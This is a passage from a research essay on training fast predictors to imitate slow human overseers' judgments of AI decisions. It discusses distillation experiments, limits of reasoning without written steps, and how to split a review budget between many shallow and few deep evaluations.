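More labels also help, and a large network can need a lot of them. In the chess experiments, networks with 7 million parameters or more overfitted when trained on 10,000 games, even though those games supplied 17 million rated moves. They didn't overfit with 100,000 games. These networks started with no knowledge of chess, so a language model that already knows the subject should need far fewer labels.

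#### What each label contains

A model learns more from a label that rates an option than from one that names the best option. Ruoss and colleagues trained one network to predict Stockfish's ratings of moves and another to copy its chosen move, with 40 million examples each. The network that predicted ratings was about 250 Elo points stronger, enough to score roughly 81 points in 100 games against the other, possibly because the copying network saw only good moves and never learned how bad the others were. By the same reasoning, an overseer who spends five hours on a decision could help the predictor by also rating the options the research assistant rejected.

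The scale also needs to separate very good outcomes from the best ones. Stockfish rated every forced win 100%, whether it took three moves or five, so the chess network couldn't distinguish quick wins from slow ones. In winning positions, it sometimes switched between plans and allowed a draw. The researchers had to let Stockfish choose the move in such cases.

Jin and colleagues avoided a similar loss by having the student learn the teacher's probability for each possible score. A teacher that leans slightly below 4 and one that leans slightly above it would both write "4", but their probabilities differ, and the student can learn the difference. The training penalises the student according to how far its probabilities are from the teacher's:

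loss = average over images of Σₛ q(s) × log( q(s) / p(s) )

Here q(s) is the teacher's probability for score s after reasoning, and p(s) is the student's probability without reasoning. The loss is zero only if the two sets of probabilities match on every image.

The student also can't reproduce a judgment that depended on information it never receives. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) deals with a teacher that writes grading criteria for a student to imitate. If the teacher has already seen a good and a bad answer, its criteria may reflect details missing from the task, which is all the student sees. The remedy is to show the teacher only what the student will see, have it make several attempts and keep the ones that turn out well. The chess network had the same problem with the rule that a game is drawn when a position occurs three times. Its input was the current position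 without the earlier moves, so it couldn't anticipate a repetition.

#### Better teachers and their mistakes

The evidence is mixed on whether a more accurate teacher produces a more accurate student. Ruoss and colleagues trained a small network on Stockfish's ratings and varied how long the engine spent on each move. The network solved 84.0% of 1,000 puzzles when Stockfish had 0.05 seconds per move, 85.4% with 0.1 seconds, 84.3% with 0.2 and 83.3% with 0.5. With so few puzzles, these differences are probably noise. The network had only 9 million parameters, so it may have been too small to benefit from better ratings.

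*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares two teachers with nearly equal accuracy, 58.98% and 58.92%. One had learned to reason more briefly, and its student scored 56.88%, while the other teacher's student scored 58.96%. The paper suggests that the shorter reasoning skipped steps the smaller student needed. This result applies to students that learn to reason and may not matter for those that copy only the verdict.

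As with a human overseer, a student can average out an AI teacher's random mistakes but will copy its consistent ones.

In *SRR-Judge*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried to remove both kinds of mistake. Their judge rates each step taken by an AI agent that answers hard questions by searching the web. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.1, rated every step five times, and the researchers took the majority rating. They then discarded whole searches where the ratings conflicted with the result, such as highly rated searches that ended in a wrong answer. They trained a model with 32 billion parameters on the remaining searches.

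The student's average ratings had a correlation of 0.479 with whether the agent's final answer was correct, higher than the much larger teacher's. But the researchers had used the correct answers to filter the training data, which gave the student information that the teacher's ratings alone didn't contain. The improvement therefore comes partly from the filtering, which developers can do only where somebody can check the final answers. The student costs less to run than its teacher, but it still writes an explanation with each rating, so it is much slower than a judge that outputs a single number.

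### Unfamiliar input

The retained fractions for images come from a test set that Jin and colleagues collected and annotated in the same way as their training data. A distilled judge could do well on that set and still fail on a kind of image it had never seen. The chess results are somewhat reassuring, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so the network must have learned something more general than a list of positions.

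The choice of training positions had a large effect, though. Ruoss and colleagues normally removed duplicates, so a common opening counted no more than a position that occurred once. When they trained a small network on positions in proportion to how often people reached them, it solved 49.9% of the puzzles, down from 83.3%. Its agreement with Stockfish's best move in ordinary positions fell from 63.0% to 48.2%, although that test also excluded duplicates, which favoured the network trained without them. The researchers attribute the drop to less varied training data.

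Simple random review can select many similar decisions. If half of a research assistant's decisions concern the same few news sites, about half of the five-hour reviews will too. These reviews give a fair estimate of the predictor's average error, but the predictor learns little from them about rare sources. Developers could keep the random sample for measurement and train the predictor on a more varied set. A later section covers ways to choose that set.

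A second result shows how badly a predictor can fail outside its training data. Stockfish rates only legal moves, so the chess network's training data had no ratings for illegal ones. In normal play, a separate program lists the legal moves and the network chooses among them. When it could choose from all possible moves, including illegal ones, it picked a legal move 0.5% of the time in ordinary positions and 10.5% of the time in puzzles. Its ratings of illegal moves were arbitrary, and at least one was usually higher than its rating of the best legal move. A network trained to copy Stockfish's choices had learned which moves occur, and it picked a legal move more than 99% of the time.

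An AI system that can propose any action could have the same problem. If the overseer has only reviewed sensible options, the predictor's scores for absurd ones may be meaningless, and the system could choose an absurd option because it takes whichever scores highest. Reviewing some bad options would help, as would a rule that excludes options unlike any the overseer has reviewed.

For judges made from language models, the best evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues. Their judge outperformed its teacher on 3,736 searches for questions from four collections that they hadn't used in training. But the searches came from the same four AI models that had produced the training data, so the test doesn't show how the judge would rate an agent that searches differently.

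*RoboAlign-R1* updates its fast judge at regular intervals because the video model, which produces the judge's input, changes as it trains. Each time, the slow judge scores a fresh batch of videos and the fast judge learns from the new scores. This is close to Christiano's scheme of continued review, with an AI judge in place of the overseer.

### From AI teachers to human overseers

In each of these experiments, the fast model learned from a chess engine or another AI model. These teachers can label millions of cases and relabel any of them on request. Zhang and colleagues used at least 20,000 rated steps, and their teacher rated most of them five times. Rating each step just once would take a person about 1,700 hours at five minutes per step. An AI teacher can also give a probability for every possible score, while a person usually gives one number. To get the same information from people,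 a developer would have to ask several of them about the same case.

Teacher and student were also often closely related. The two image judges belong to the same family of models, the Llama 2 student was its own teacher, and the Taobao reward model started as a copy of the judge. A related model that learned from similar data may be easier to imitate than a person who spent an afternoon checking a source by phone. The 2018 study used human judgments, but its published results lack the quick baseline needed to calculate a retained fraction.

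The image experiment is the most informative here because it compared both models with human judgment, setting the combined human scores at 100%. The AI teacher fell 10.4 percentage points short, and the student lost another 0.9. About 92% of the student's total shortfall was therefore already present in the teacher before distillation began. Some of the teacher's shortfall was unavoidable, since individual annotators would also disagree with the combined scores. But reporting only that the student retained 94% of its teacher's advantage would leave out the larger loss, between the human scores and the teacher.

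Part of that loss may come from the annotators having context that the model lacked. They could consult a guide with 15 to 20 example images for each score, and they compared images made from the same prompt. The model had to judge one image at a time, without the examples. The researchers estimated that the example images alone would take more than 300,000 tokens, too many to give the model each time.

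The experiment also suggests that a good way to train a fast predictor is to train a large reasoning model on human scores first and then have it teach a small model. A small model taught this way got 88.6% of the pairs right, compared with 74.6% for one of the same size that learned directly from the human scores. A reasoning judge may be able to learn more from a limited number of human evaluations and then label as many further cases as the fast model needs. Jin and colleagues' annotators scored images against a detailed guide, and it is unknown whether the method would work as well for five-hour reviews, where there would be far fewer human labels and no guide to most of the decisions.

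## Which kinds of deliberation cannot be reduced to a quick prediction?

Larger networks and more labels recover some of the accuracy a fast predictor loses, but they help much less when the overseer reached a verdict through a process the predictor can't reproduce. The overseer may have seen documents that the predictor never receives. The reasoning may take more consecutive steps than the predictor can perform. Or the overseer may have tried many possibilities and discarded most of them, and that kind of search is hard to teach from a written record.

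### Evidence the predictor never sees

Suppose the research assistant finds 1,000 sources that look alike to the predictor, which sees only the text and the name of the site. The overseer phones authors and checks registers of corrections, then approves 700 sources and rejects 300. The predictor can't tell the two groups apart, so it has to give every source the same score, p. If approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the average squared error is

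0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21

The best possible score is therefore 0.7, which still leaves an error of 0.21. More labels bring p closer to 0.7 but don't reduce the 0.21. A larger network or more time per prediction doesn't reduce it either. In general, the error can't fall below the average variance of the overseer's verdicts among decisions that look identical to the predictor.

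Inconsistent reviewers would produce the same error. Developers can find out which problem they have by asking a second team to repeat some of the reviews with the same evidence. If the teams nearly always agree, the verdicts depend on something real that the predictor lacks. If they often disagree, better evidence for the predictor won't help much.

The best remedy for missing evidence is to give it to the predictor. Suppose a computer can query the register of corrections, and the result separates 500 sources that the overseer approves 95% of the time from 500 that the overseer approves 45% of the time. The minimum error falls to (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.55)/2, or about 0.15. Each query might add a second to the prediction, which is very little compared with a five-hour review. Interviews and laboratory tests are harder to automate, so the error from lacking their results is likely to remain.

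### Acting on an uncertain approval

A policy that copies a better-informed overseer can also learn bad habits. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) gives an example with two doors, one hiding treasure and the other a tiger. An agent can listen for an unreliable clue before opening a door. The expert already knows where the treasure is and never listens, so an imitator doesn't learn to listen. It opens a door at random and gets an average return of −45 before discounting. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) shows that a student in this position learns the teacher's average behaviour over everything the student can't see. Its method adjusts the balance between imitating the teacher and learning from rewards.

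Training on approval can avoid the problem, because the overseer can give a high rating to a check that the overseer wouldn't personally need. Suppose using a sound source scores 1, using an unsound one scores 0, and leaving the source out scores 0.5. With a 70% chance that the source is sound, using it has an expected score of 0.7. Now suppose the assistant can run a check that settles the question but costs 0.05 for the delay. It would use the source if it passed and leave it out otherwise, for an expected score of

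0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.80

The assistant should therefore check first, and checking remains the best choice as long as the delay costs less than 0.15.

If no check is available, the right action depends on how bad a mistake would be, as in Christiano's bridge example. If leaving the source out scored 0.8 because readers would lose little, the assistant should leave it out. It could also mention its doubts in the summary or refer the decision to the overseer, which a later section covers.

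A single score also doesn't show how uncertain the overseer's verdict is. A score of 0.7 can mean that the overseer would certainly call the source fairly good, or that the source has a 70% chance of being excellent and a 30% chance of being worthless. Checking is worthwhile only if the verdict is uncertain, so the predictor should give a probability for each possible verdict.

### Steps that depend on one another

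A predictor can have all the evidence and still have too few steps to work through it. Current language models are *transformers*, networks that process text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the words at once, but it needs the output of the layer before it. A model with 12 layers therefore does 12 consecutive rounds of computation before it gives a one-word verdict, whether the question is short or long.

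To work out where five cups end up after a list of rearrangements, a person would follow the instructions one at a time, so a longer list takes more steps. A transformer can do the same if it writes down the cups' positions after each instruction and reads them back. Researchers call these written steps a *chain of thought*.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what researchers have proved about this question. The central idea is TC⁰, the class of problems that a circuit of simple logic gates, including gates that take a majority vote, can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The number of gates can grow at most polynomially with the input's length. P is the larger class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps.

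| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | The cup problem, but nothing that needs more than about n² steps of ordinary computation |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

Writing out about log n steps, where n is the length of the input, adds little to what a transformer can compute. For an input of 1,000 words, that is only about 10 steps. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) suggests that many step-by-step problems may need written steps in proportion to the length of the input. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with T written steps can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can.

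These results assume that the number of layers stays fixed while the input grows without limit, and that the precision of the network's arithmetic grows only slowly. Some of the results for longer chains also use a simplified form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different words. The results also assume that TC⁰ is smaller than P, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. A proof that some transformer can solve a problem doesn't show that training will find that transformer, as the 2023 paper points out.

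Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that progress on many important problems requires more consecutive steps, not just more parallel computation. They call a problem *inherently serial* if no circuit of polynomial size can solve it with a number of layers that grows only as a power of log n, which is far slower than the input length n. The cup problem is not inherently serial by this definition, because a computer can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, so 1,024 instructions take only ten rounds. Most experts nevertheless think the problem is too hard for a network with a fixed number of layers.

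Liu and colleagues suggest that problems such as simulating colliding particles, planning a series of actions and answering mathematical questions are inherently serial. Their hypothesis assumes that some problems in P are inherently serial, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. Their case for mathematics is partly an analogy. School word problems involve sums that depend on earlier ones, and working out an arbitrarily long chain of such sums is among the hardest problems in P to do in parallel. But real word problems are short, so a network with enough layers might solve them.

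Experiments give the hypothesis some support. Liu and colleagues cite results on four mathematics benchmarks in which one long chain of reasoning was more accurate than a majority vote among shorter chains that used the same number of tokens in total. In a simulated humanoid task, an eight-layer network outperformed a four-layer network whose layers were 16 times as wide.

The hypothesis concerns only the hardest cases and exact solutions. In practice, most cases may have a shortcut, and an approximate answer may be good enough for predicting verdicts. For example, chess rewards deep search, but the network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to play without search kept more than half of its teacher's advantage. The theory gives good reason to expect that a fast predictor will fail on some reviews, but it doesn't identify which ones.

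Researchers measure how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* asks models to answer mathematics problems immediately, then estimates how long a person would need for the problems that a model gets right half the time. The human times are estimates by a language model, Claude Opus 4.5. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* extends the method to 43 benchmarks in different fields. A developer could test a predictor in a similar way by grouping the sampled reviews by the length of the overseer's reasoning and checking at what length the predictor's accuracy falls.

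### Searches that leave no usable record

If one pass isn't enough, the predictor can be trained on the overseer's written reasoning, but Patel (2026), in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, found that this can fail badly when the reasoning is a search. Patel, an independent researcher, used nine kinds of puzzle from a public competition. For each kind, he wrote a program that solved the puzzles, turned its steps into text, and trained a 30-billion-parameter language model on them.

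| Puzzle | Program | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Roman numerals, unit conversion, falling objects, substitution ciphers | 100% | 99–100% |
| Arithmetic with a hidden operation | 95% | 83% |
| Hidden rules for changing strings of eight bits | 99% | 68% |
| Arithmetic with digits replaced by symbols | 71% | 1–7% |

The arithmetic rows cover puzzles whose examples include the operator used in the question. In the symbol puzzles, both the digits and the operations are disguised. No single example reveals the code, so the program tries different assignments of digits to symbols and backtracks whenever an example rules one out. About a quarter of these puzzles don't contain enough information to settle the answer, but that limits the program too, so it doesn't explain the gap.

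Patel tried eleven ways of writing out the search, as well as reinforcement learning, and accuracy never exceeded 7%. The model learned to write lines that looked like the program's checks without making the conclusion depend on the calculation. In one line, it needed a product ending in 4 and correctly worked out that 6 × 4 ends in 4, but then concluded that nothing matched and rejected the right possibility. In the most common type of elimination line, the arithmetic was right every time, but the conclusion was right only 35% of the time.

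The failure showed up only when the model had to write a whole solution itself, not in the training figures. The model predicted the next word of the training examples almost perfectly, because in those examples the stock conclusion always appeared where it was correct.

Patel then gave the model the code that linked symbols to digits, so that it could work through the puzzle without searching. Accuracy rose from 3% to 57% on a test of 42 puzzles. Giving it half of the code raised accuracy to only 5%. Patel takes this as evidence that the model can learn to reason forward step by step but not to search. The test shows that finding the code is the hard part. But the code is also a large part of the answer, so the test doesn't fully separate the difficulty of searching from the puzzle's general difficulty.

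Three other models, with 3 to 21 billion parameters, scored 1% to 4% after the same training. Patel also prompted two much larger models without training them. One solved one puzzle out of 20, and the other solved none. All of these models had to finish within 7,680 tokens. This is one author's study of artificial puzzles, with one training run for each setting. Current reasoning models with a higher token limit might do much better.

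The study is still a reason for caution about using an overseer's notes as training data. A reviewer might write "checked the alternatives, none fits", and a model could learn to write this without checking anything. Asking reviewers to put the reason beside each conclusion may not prevent this, since Patel tried it and it didn't fix the failures on the symbol puzzles.

### Letting the predictor think

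A model may do better if it searches in its own way. On the eight-bit puzzles, Patel's handwritten solutions led to only about 5% accuracy. He then trained the model on its own attempts that had reached the right answer. Two rounds of this raised accuracy from 53% to 68%.

A developer could do the same with reviews by having the predictor reason about each sampled decision and keeping the attempts that reach the overseer's verdict. But this filter is much weaker for reviews than for puzzles. A wrong argument rarely produces the right string of eight bits, but it reaches the right verdict half the time if the only choices are approve and reject. Detailed ratings or several separate findings from the overseer would make lucky guesses less common.

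Reasoning also takes much longer than a quick prediction. If a quick prediction takes 20 milliseconds, scoring a million decisions takes about 5.6 hours. Reasoning for a minute about each decision would take about 16,700 hours of machine time. That is still far less than five million hours of human review, and many machines can share the work. But an approval-directed agent that compares 20 options for each decision would need 20 times as much machine time.

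Models can also take extra steps without writing them down. A *looped* transformer runs its input through the same layers repeatedly. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), earlier work shows that such a model can carry out any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, using as many repetitions as the chain has steps. Each repetition still takes time, so looping doesn't make a long calculation quick. It also leaves no written reasoning for the overseer to inspect.

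### Removing the written steps gradually

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, tried to get the benefit of written steps without the delay. They first trained a model to write out its steps before answering. For 12 × 34, it would write 48 + 360 and then the answer, 408. They then deleted the steps one token at a time, starting with the first, and continued training after each deletion until the model had to answer immediately.

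With this method, GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, multiplied two nine-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time. The same model trained only on questions and answers got none right. A version that wrote out its steps was always right but took 11 times as long. The model couldn't learn to multiply 11-digit numbers without any written steps. When Deng and colleagues kept some of the steps, it was right more than 70% of the time and ran four times as fast as the version that wrote out all of them.

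The results for school word problems were weaker. The last column shows the retained fraction, where the written method is the slow evaluator and ordinary training without steps is the quick baseline.

| Model | No steps | Steps removed gradually | Written steps | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% | 61% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% | 67% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% | 7% |
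| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% | 43% |

Phi-3 gained the most from writing out its steps and kept the smallest share of that gain when it had to stop writing them. With only four models, we can't tell whether this pattern is general.

The method makes prediction as fast as an immediate answer, but training takes much longer. For nine-digit multiplication, Deng and colleagues removed eight reasoning tokens in each pass through the data, so removing all 246 took about 31 passes. On seven-digit numbers, removing 16 per pass made training fail. Even at eight per pass, one of two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random starting point failed. At that rate, removing 10,000 tokens of reasoning from a long review would take 1,250 passes. The training data would also need written reasoning for more decisions than an overseer could supply without help from a reasoning model.

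### Relying on a shortcut

Nine-digit multiplication involves far more written steps than GPT-2 Small has layers, so the model can't be performing the same steps internally, one after another. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, examined a two-layer model that Deng's method had trained to multiply four-digit numbers perfectly. The model had replaced a long sequence of steps with a few rounds of parallel work. The first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at different positions in the text, and the second layer collected the results it needed for each digit of the answer.

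This doesn't contradict the theory, because multiplication belongs to TC⁰. The difficulty was in training. Ordinary training on questions and answers left the same two-layer model below 1% accuracy, and a 12-layer network did no better. Bai and colleagues then trained a model to predict the running total as well, and it learned to multiply perfectly without seeing any written steps. An overseer could try recording intermediate findings, such as whether the dates in a source are consistent, and training the predictor to estimate them along with the verdict.

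*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of multiplication to writing the numbers in a line. When the digits' products are arranged in a grid, each step needs only nearby information, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. The model still applies its small rule repeatedly, so the grid reduces its size more than the number of steps. A predictor may therefore fail because of how a developer presents the problem rather than because of the deliberation itself.

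The winners of Patel's competition found a shortcut for the symbol puzzles. A puzzle can have about 50 billion combinations of codes and operations, far too many to write out. They computed the possibilities in advance, sorted them into 4,205 patterns of repeated symbols, and trained the model to memorise the possible solutions for each pattern. Given a new puzzle, the model recalled a short list of these solutions and checked it against the examples. The team scored 92% across all nine tasks, compared with 86% for Patel's best entry.

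These shortcuts are fast to use because most of the work happens before the predictor sees a decision. The winning model still had to write out its checks, but they fitted within the token limit. The catalogue was possible because the puzzles followed fixed rules and a computer could list every pattern, whereas nobody can list every way a source might mislead. A predictor might learn signs that usually accompany the overseer's verdict, such as a missing date, but those signs can stop matching the verdict when sources change.

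## Should a fixed budget buy many shallow evaluations or a few deep ones?

A predictor can't learn to use evidence it never receives, however many reviews it is trained on. For what it can learn, the developer has to decide how much of the overseer's time to spend on each review. Longer reviews are usually more accurate, but a fixed budget allows fewer of them.

### A simple budget model

Suppose an evaluation of depth d costs c(d) hours. A budget of B hours then buys n = B / c(d) evaluations, and a simple model of the predictor's squared error is

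error = b(d)² + k × v(d) / n

Here b is the *systematic error*, meaning the mistakes that all reviewers working at that depth tend to share, such as trusting any source with a professional layout. The *noise*, v, is the remaining variance, which comes from lapses and differences between reviewers. k is the difficulty of the learning problem. In linear regression, which fits one coefficient to each feature of a decision, k is roughly the number of coefficients. Real predictors won't follow this formula exactly, and the figures below are only for illustration.

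Let k be 100. A quick evaluation takes 1 minute and has b = 0.2 and v = 0.25. A slow one takes 60 minutes and has b = 0.05 and v = 0.10.

| Budget | Quick evaluations | Error | Slow evaluations | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 6,000 | 0.044 | 100 | 0.103 |
| 256 hours | 15,360 | 0.042 | 256 | 0.042 |
| 1,000 hours | 60,000 | 0.040 | 1,000 | 0.013 |

With 100 hours, the quick evaluations are clearly better. Ten times the budget hardly improves them, because more labels reduce their noise but not their systematic error, which still contributes 0.2² = 0.04. The slow evaluations start out worse but keep improving as the budget grows.

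Setting the two errors equal gives the budget at which slow evaluations take the lead:

B = k × (slow cost × slow noise − quick cost × quick noise) / (quick b² − slow b²)

= 100 × (0.1 − 0.0042) / (0.04 − 0.0025) = 256 hours

The break-even budget is proportional to k. For a predictor that starts with good knowledge of the subject, k might be 10, and slow evaluations would be the better choice for budgets above about 26 hours. If k were 1,000, the budget would have to exceed about 2,560 hours. In this model, having a capable language model as the predictor is therefore a reason to spend more time on each review.

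The slow evaluations are the better use of the budget only because they have less systematic error. Each takes 60 times as long as a quick one but has only 2.5 times less noise variance, so averaging an hour of quick evaluations leaves 1/24 as much noise variance as averaging an hour of slow ones. If longer reviews only made reviewers more consistent, they would rarely be worth the extra time.

An evaluation of intermediate depth can have a lower error than both. Suppose a ten-minute evaluation has b = 0.1 and v = 0.15. It has the lowest error of the three for any budget between about 70 and 1,000 hours. Its error is 0.035 at 100 hours, and at 1,000 hours it ties with the hour-long evaluation at 0.0125.

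The formula is least reliable when n is no larger than k, as with the 100 slow evaluations in the table. A predictor trained from scratch on so few examples could do much worse than 0.103.

A developer can estimate the quantities in a pilot. If two quick reviewers independently score the same decisions, half of their average squared difference is the quick noise. Two slow reviewers give the slow noise in the same way. The average squared difference between quick and slow scores, minus the quick and slow noise, is the square of the systematic gap between the two depths. To estimate k, the developer can train the predictor on half of the labels and then on all of them, since under the model the error falls by kv/n. Two one-hour reviews of each of 50 decisions would take 100 hours. The pilot can't reveal mistakes that slow reviewers also make.

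### Several evaluations of the same decision

The developer could also have several people evaluate each decision and average their scores. In the model, this changes nothing. With r evaluations per decision, averaging divides the noise by r, but the same budget covers only n/r decisions, so the noise term is still kv/n. The systematic error stays too, because the reviewers share it. If the right verdicts also vary in ways the predictor can't explain, with variance u, the noise term becomes

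k × (u + v/r) / (n/r) = k × (ru + v) / n

This is smallest when r is 1, so the developer should spread the evaluations over as many decisions as possible.

Repetition can still help for reasons that the model leaves out. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, randomly flipped some of the labels in 12 datasets with known yes-or-no labels and trained decision trees on the result. If mistakes are independent, a majority of three labels is right 78% of the time when each label is right 70% of the time, and 97% of the time when each is right 90% of the time. In the second case, further labels add little.

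An experiment on a dataset of mushrooms compared buying new labels for the same examples with buying new examples. Relabelling worked better when labels were right 60% of the time and the learner already had 100 examples, but new examples worked better when labels were right 80% of the time and it had only 50. Relabelling is the better choice once additional examples have stopped helping much and poor labels are limiting the learner's performance.

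Labelling each example several times also helps when examples are expensive to prepare. In another test, preparing an example cost three times as much as labelling it, and labels were right 60% of the time. Buying five labels for each example beat buying one on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. Logging an AI system's decisions costs almost nothing, which favours single reviews. But if four of the five hours in a review went into collecting evidence, a second reviewer using the same file would need only one hour, a fifth of the time a new case would take. Any gaps in the file would affect both reviews.

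Sheng and colleagues got more from relabelling by choosing which examples to relabel. Picking examples where the existing labels conflicted and a trained model's predictions were uncertain gave an average accuracy of 79.5% over the 12 datasets, compared with 73.7% for relabelling all examples equally. A simpler rule, which picked the examples with the most mixed labels, did worse in the long run than relabelling all examples equally. It used most of the budget on a few examples and never relabelled those whose early labels all agreed but were wrong.

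The flipped labels had no systematic errors, and Sheng and colleagues warn that real labellers make correlated mistakes, which voting doesn't cancel out.

### Using the model to check the reviewers

Repeated labels also reveal which reviewers are unreliable, but *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) showed that a developer can often learn this from one label per example. The paper's method trains a model on all the labels, then compares each reviewer's labels with the model's predictions. A careful reviewer agrees with the model more often than one who guesses. The method then gives the careful reviewers' labels more weight and trains the model again. Two rounds were enough in the experiments.

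For yes-or-no labels from equally good workers, they proved an upper limit on the trained model's error. The limit grows with the square root of the number of labels per example and shrinks as the combined label becomes more reliable. One label per example gives the lowest limit if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. The actual error may not follow this limit closely, though, and in the experiments single labels were best even with much less accurate workers. In one test on images from ten categories, a fifth of the simulated workers were always right and the rest guessed, and single labels gave the best model even though only 28% of labels were right.

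In that test, the standard method for combining labels, which ignores the model's predictions, did better with five labels per example than with one. So the best number of labels per example depends on how the developer uses them. Khetan and colleagues also used the real crowdsourced labels from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs in which workers had marked the objects. With a budget of 35,000 labels, one label per photograph was again best.

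A slow overseer may not supply enough labels for this kind of check. In the ten-category test, 100 workers labelled 50,000 images, or about 500 each. A reviewer who takes five hours per decision would need 2,500 hours to make 500 decisions. With only ten reviews from each person, the developer would learn little about who is careful, so it would be sensible to have some decisions reviewed twice.

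It is also expensive to check annotators the traditional way, by having an expert inspect a sample of each one's work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) concludes that if annotators produce 1,000 comparisons a week, the expert must inspect a few hundred for each of them. At that point, a company could hire the experts to annotate instead.

### Recent work on items and raters

In most of the recent experiments, many shallow evaluations worked better than a few deep ones. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) trained search models on queries paired with relevant passages. The researchers kept the total number of relevant passages fixed and labelled one for every query, two for half of the queries, three for a third or four for a quarter. The ranking of the top results got worse with each step towards fewer queries.

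*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) predicts how a panel of annotators will judge an item when only some of them have voted. In simulations with 15 budget settings, spreading the votes over all items always beat concentrating them on a few, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. Each further vote on the same item helped less than the one before. On three collections of conversations labelled for emotion, the second additional vote improved the forecast 32% to 38% as much as the first.

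An existing prediction can also replace a second rater. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) paid crowdworkers to test explanations of what individual neurons in an image model respond to. It aimed to spend about $0.70 per explanation, enough for 175 ratings at $0.004 each. For most budgets, expected error was lowest with two raters per image when the analysis started with no information, and with one rater when it started with another model's guess.

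Evaluation sets can instead need fewer items with more raters on each. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied how many items and raters a reproducible comparison between models needs. On every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for at least one measure of performance, and the design that needed the fewest ratings nearly always had more than ten raters per item, which leaves fewer than 100 items. Measures that depend on the whole spread of opinions benefited most from additional raters. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* illustrates why with two comments that get the same majority verdict, so a single label can't record that raters are much more divided about one than the other.

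The best number of raters per item rises further once the analysis accounts for each rater's habits. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), it rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on a set of toxicity ratings. These results apply when the developer wants to measure how people disagree. A developer training a predictor of one overseer's average verdict doesn't need to know the spread on each item, so single labels on more decisions are usually better.

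#### Quality and quantity in preference data

Developers usually train reward models on shallow evaluations, in which a person picks the better of two answers. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), each comparison takes 10 seconds to 5 minutes and costs $0.10 to $0.70. An expert would charge $1,200 to grade one attempt at replicating a research paper, and the same money would buy between 1,700 and 12,000 comparisons.

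However, when the Skywork team added 12 million uncurated comparisons to a small starting set, the reward model hardly improved. Curated comparisons kept improving it, and the team concluded that hundreds of thousands of curated pairs were enough to beat earlier models. The small gain from uncurated data fits the budget model if those comparisons shared systematic errors. They may also have been redundant, which would limit the gain even without errors.

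### What more depth buys

Deeper evaluation is worthwhile when it removes systematic errors, but extra time alone may do little to remove them. In the 2018 study with hidden slow answers, a few more minutes improved people's accuracy by less than the researchers had hoped. AI assistance might help more in the same time, for example by pointing out a flaw or presenting the case for each side.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, received some form of help and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic.

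In the debate condition, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements in three turns of at most 100 words. In the comparison condition, participants questioned a single AI adviser assigned either the true or the false statement. Some participants read a debate and then discussed it in a small group.

| Help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
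| Reading a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Reading a debate, before a group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Discussing it in a group | 63.0% | 62.2% |

A 600-word debate takes about two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so the gain of 16.3 percentage points comes to about 6.5 points per minute of human time. The groups talked for 3 to 10 minutes, and accuracy did not improve.

The 6.5-point figure is probably too high. People in the debate condition started below 50%, so anyone who dropped a false belief and guessed would also have improved. The debate group finished about nine points higher than people who questioned an adviser, or 3.5 points per minute of reading. With roughly 100 people in each condition, the standard error of that gap is about seven points, so even its direction is uncertain.

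If the improvement is real, more labels couldn't have provided it, because voting lowers accuracy when each voter is usually wrong. A majority of 11 independent voters would be right about 28% of the time before the debate and 70% after it. Accuracy varies between questions, so an actual crowd would do well on some and badly on others. But where most people start with the same false belief, a developer gains more from a few minutes of debate than from a larger crowd.

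Adding judges helped a little once people had read a debate. Among everyone who read one, including those who later joined a discussion, individuals were right 61.3% of the time, majority votes 62.5%, and confidence-weighted votes 65.3%. If three such people had made independent errors, their majority vote would have been right about 67% of the time. The shortfall could be due to shared mistakes or to chance. At three times the cost or more, the gain looks like worse value than having the extra people judge new cases.

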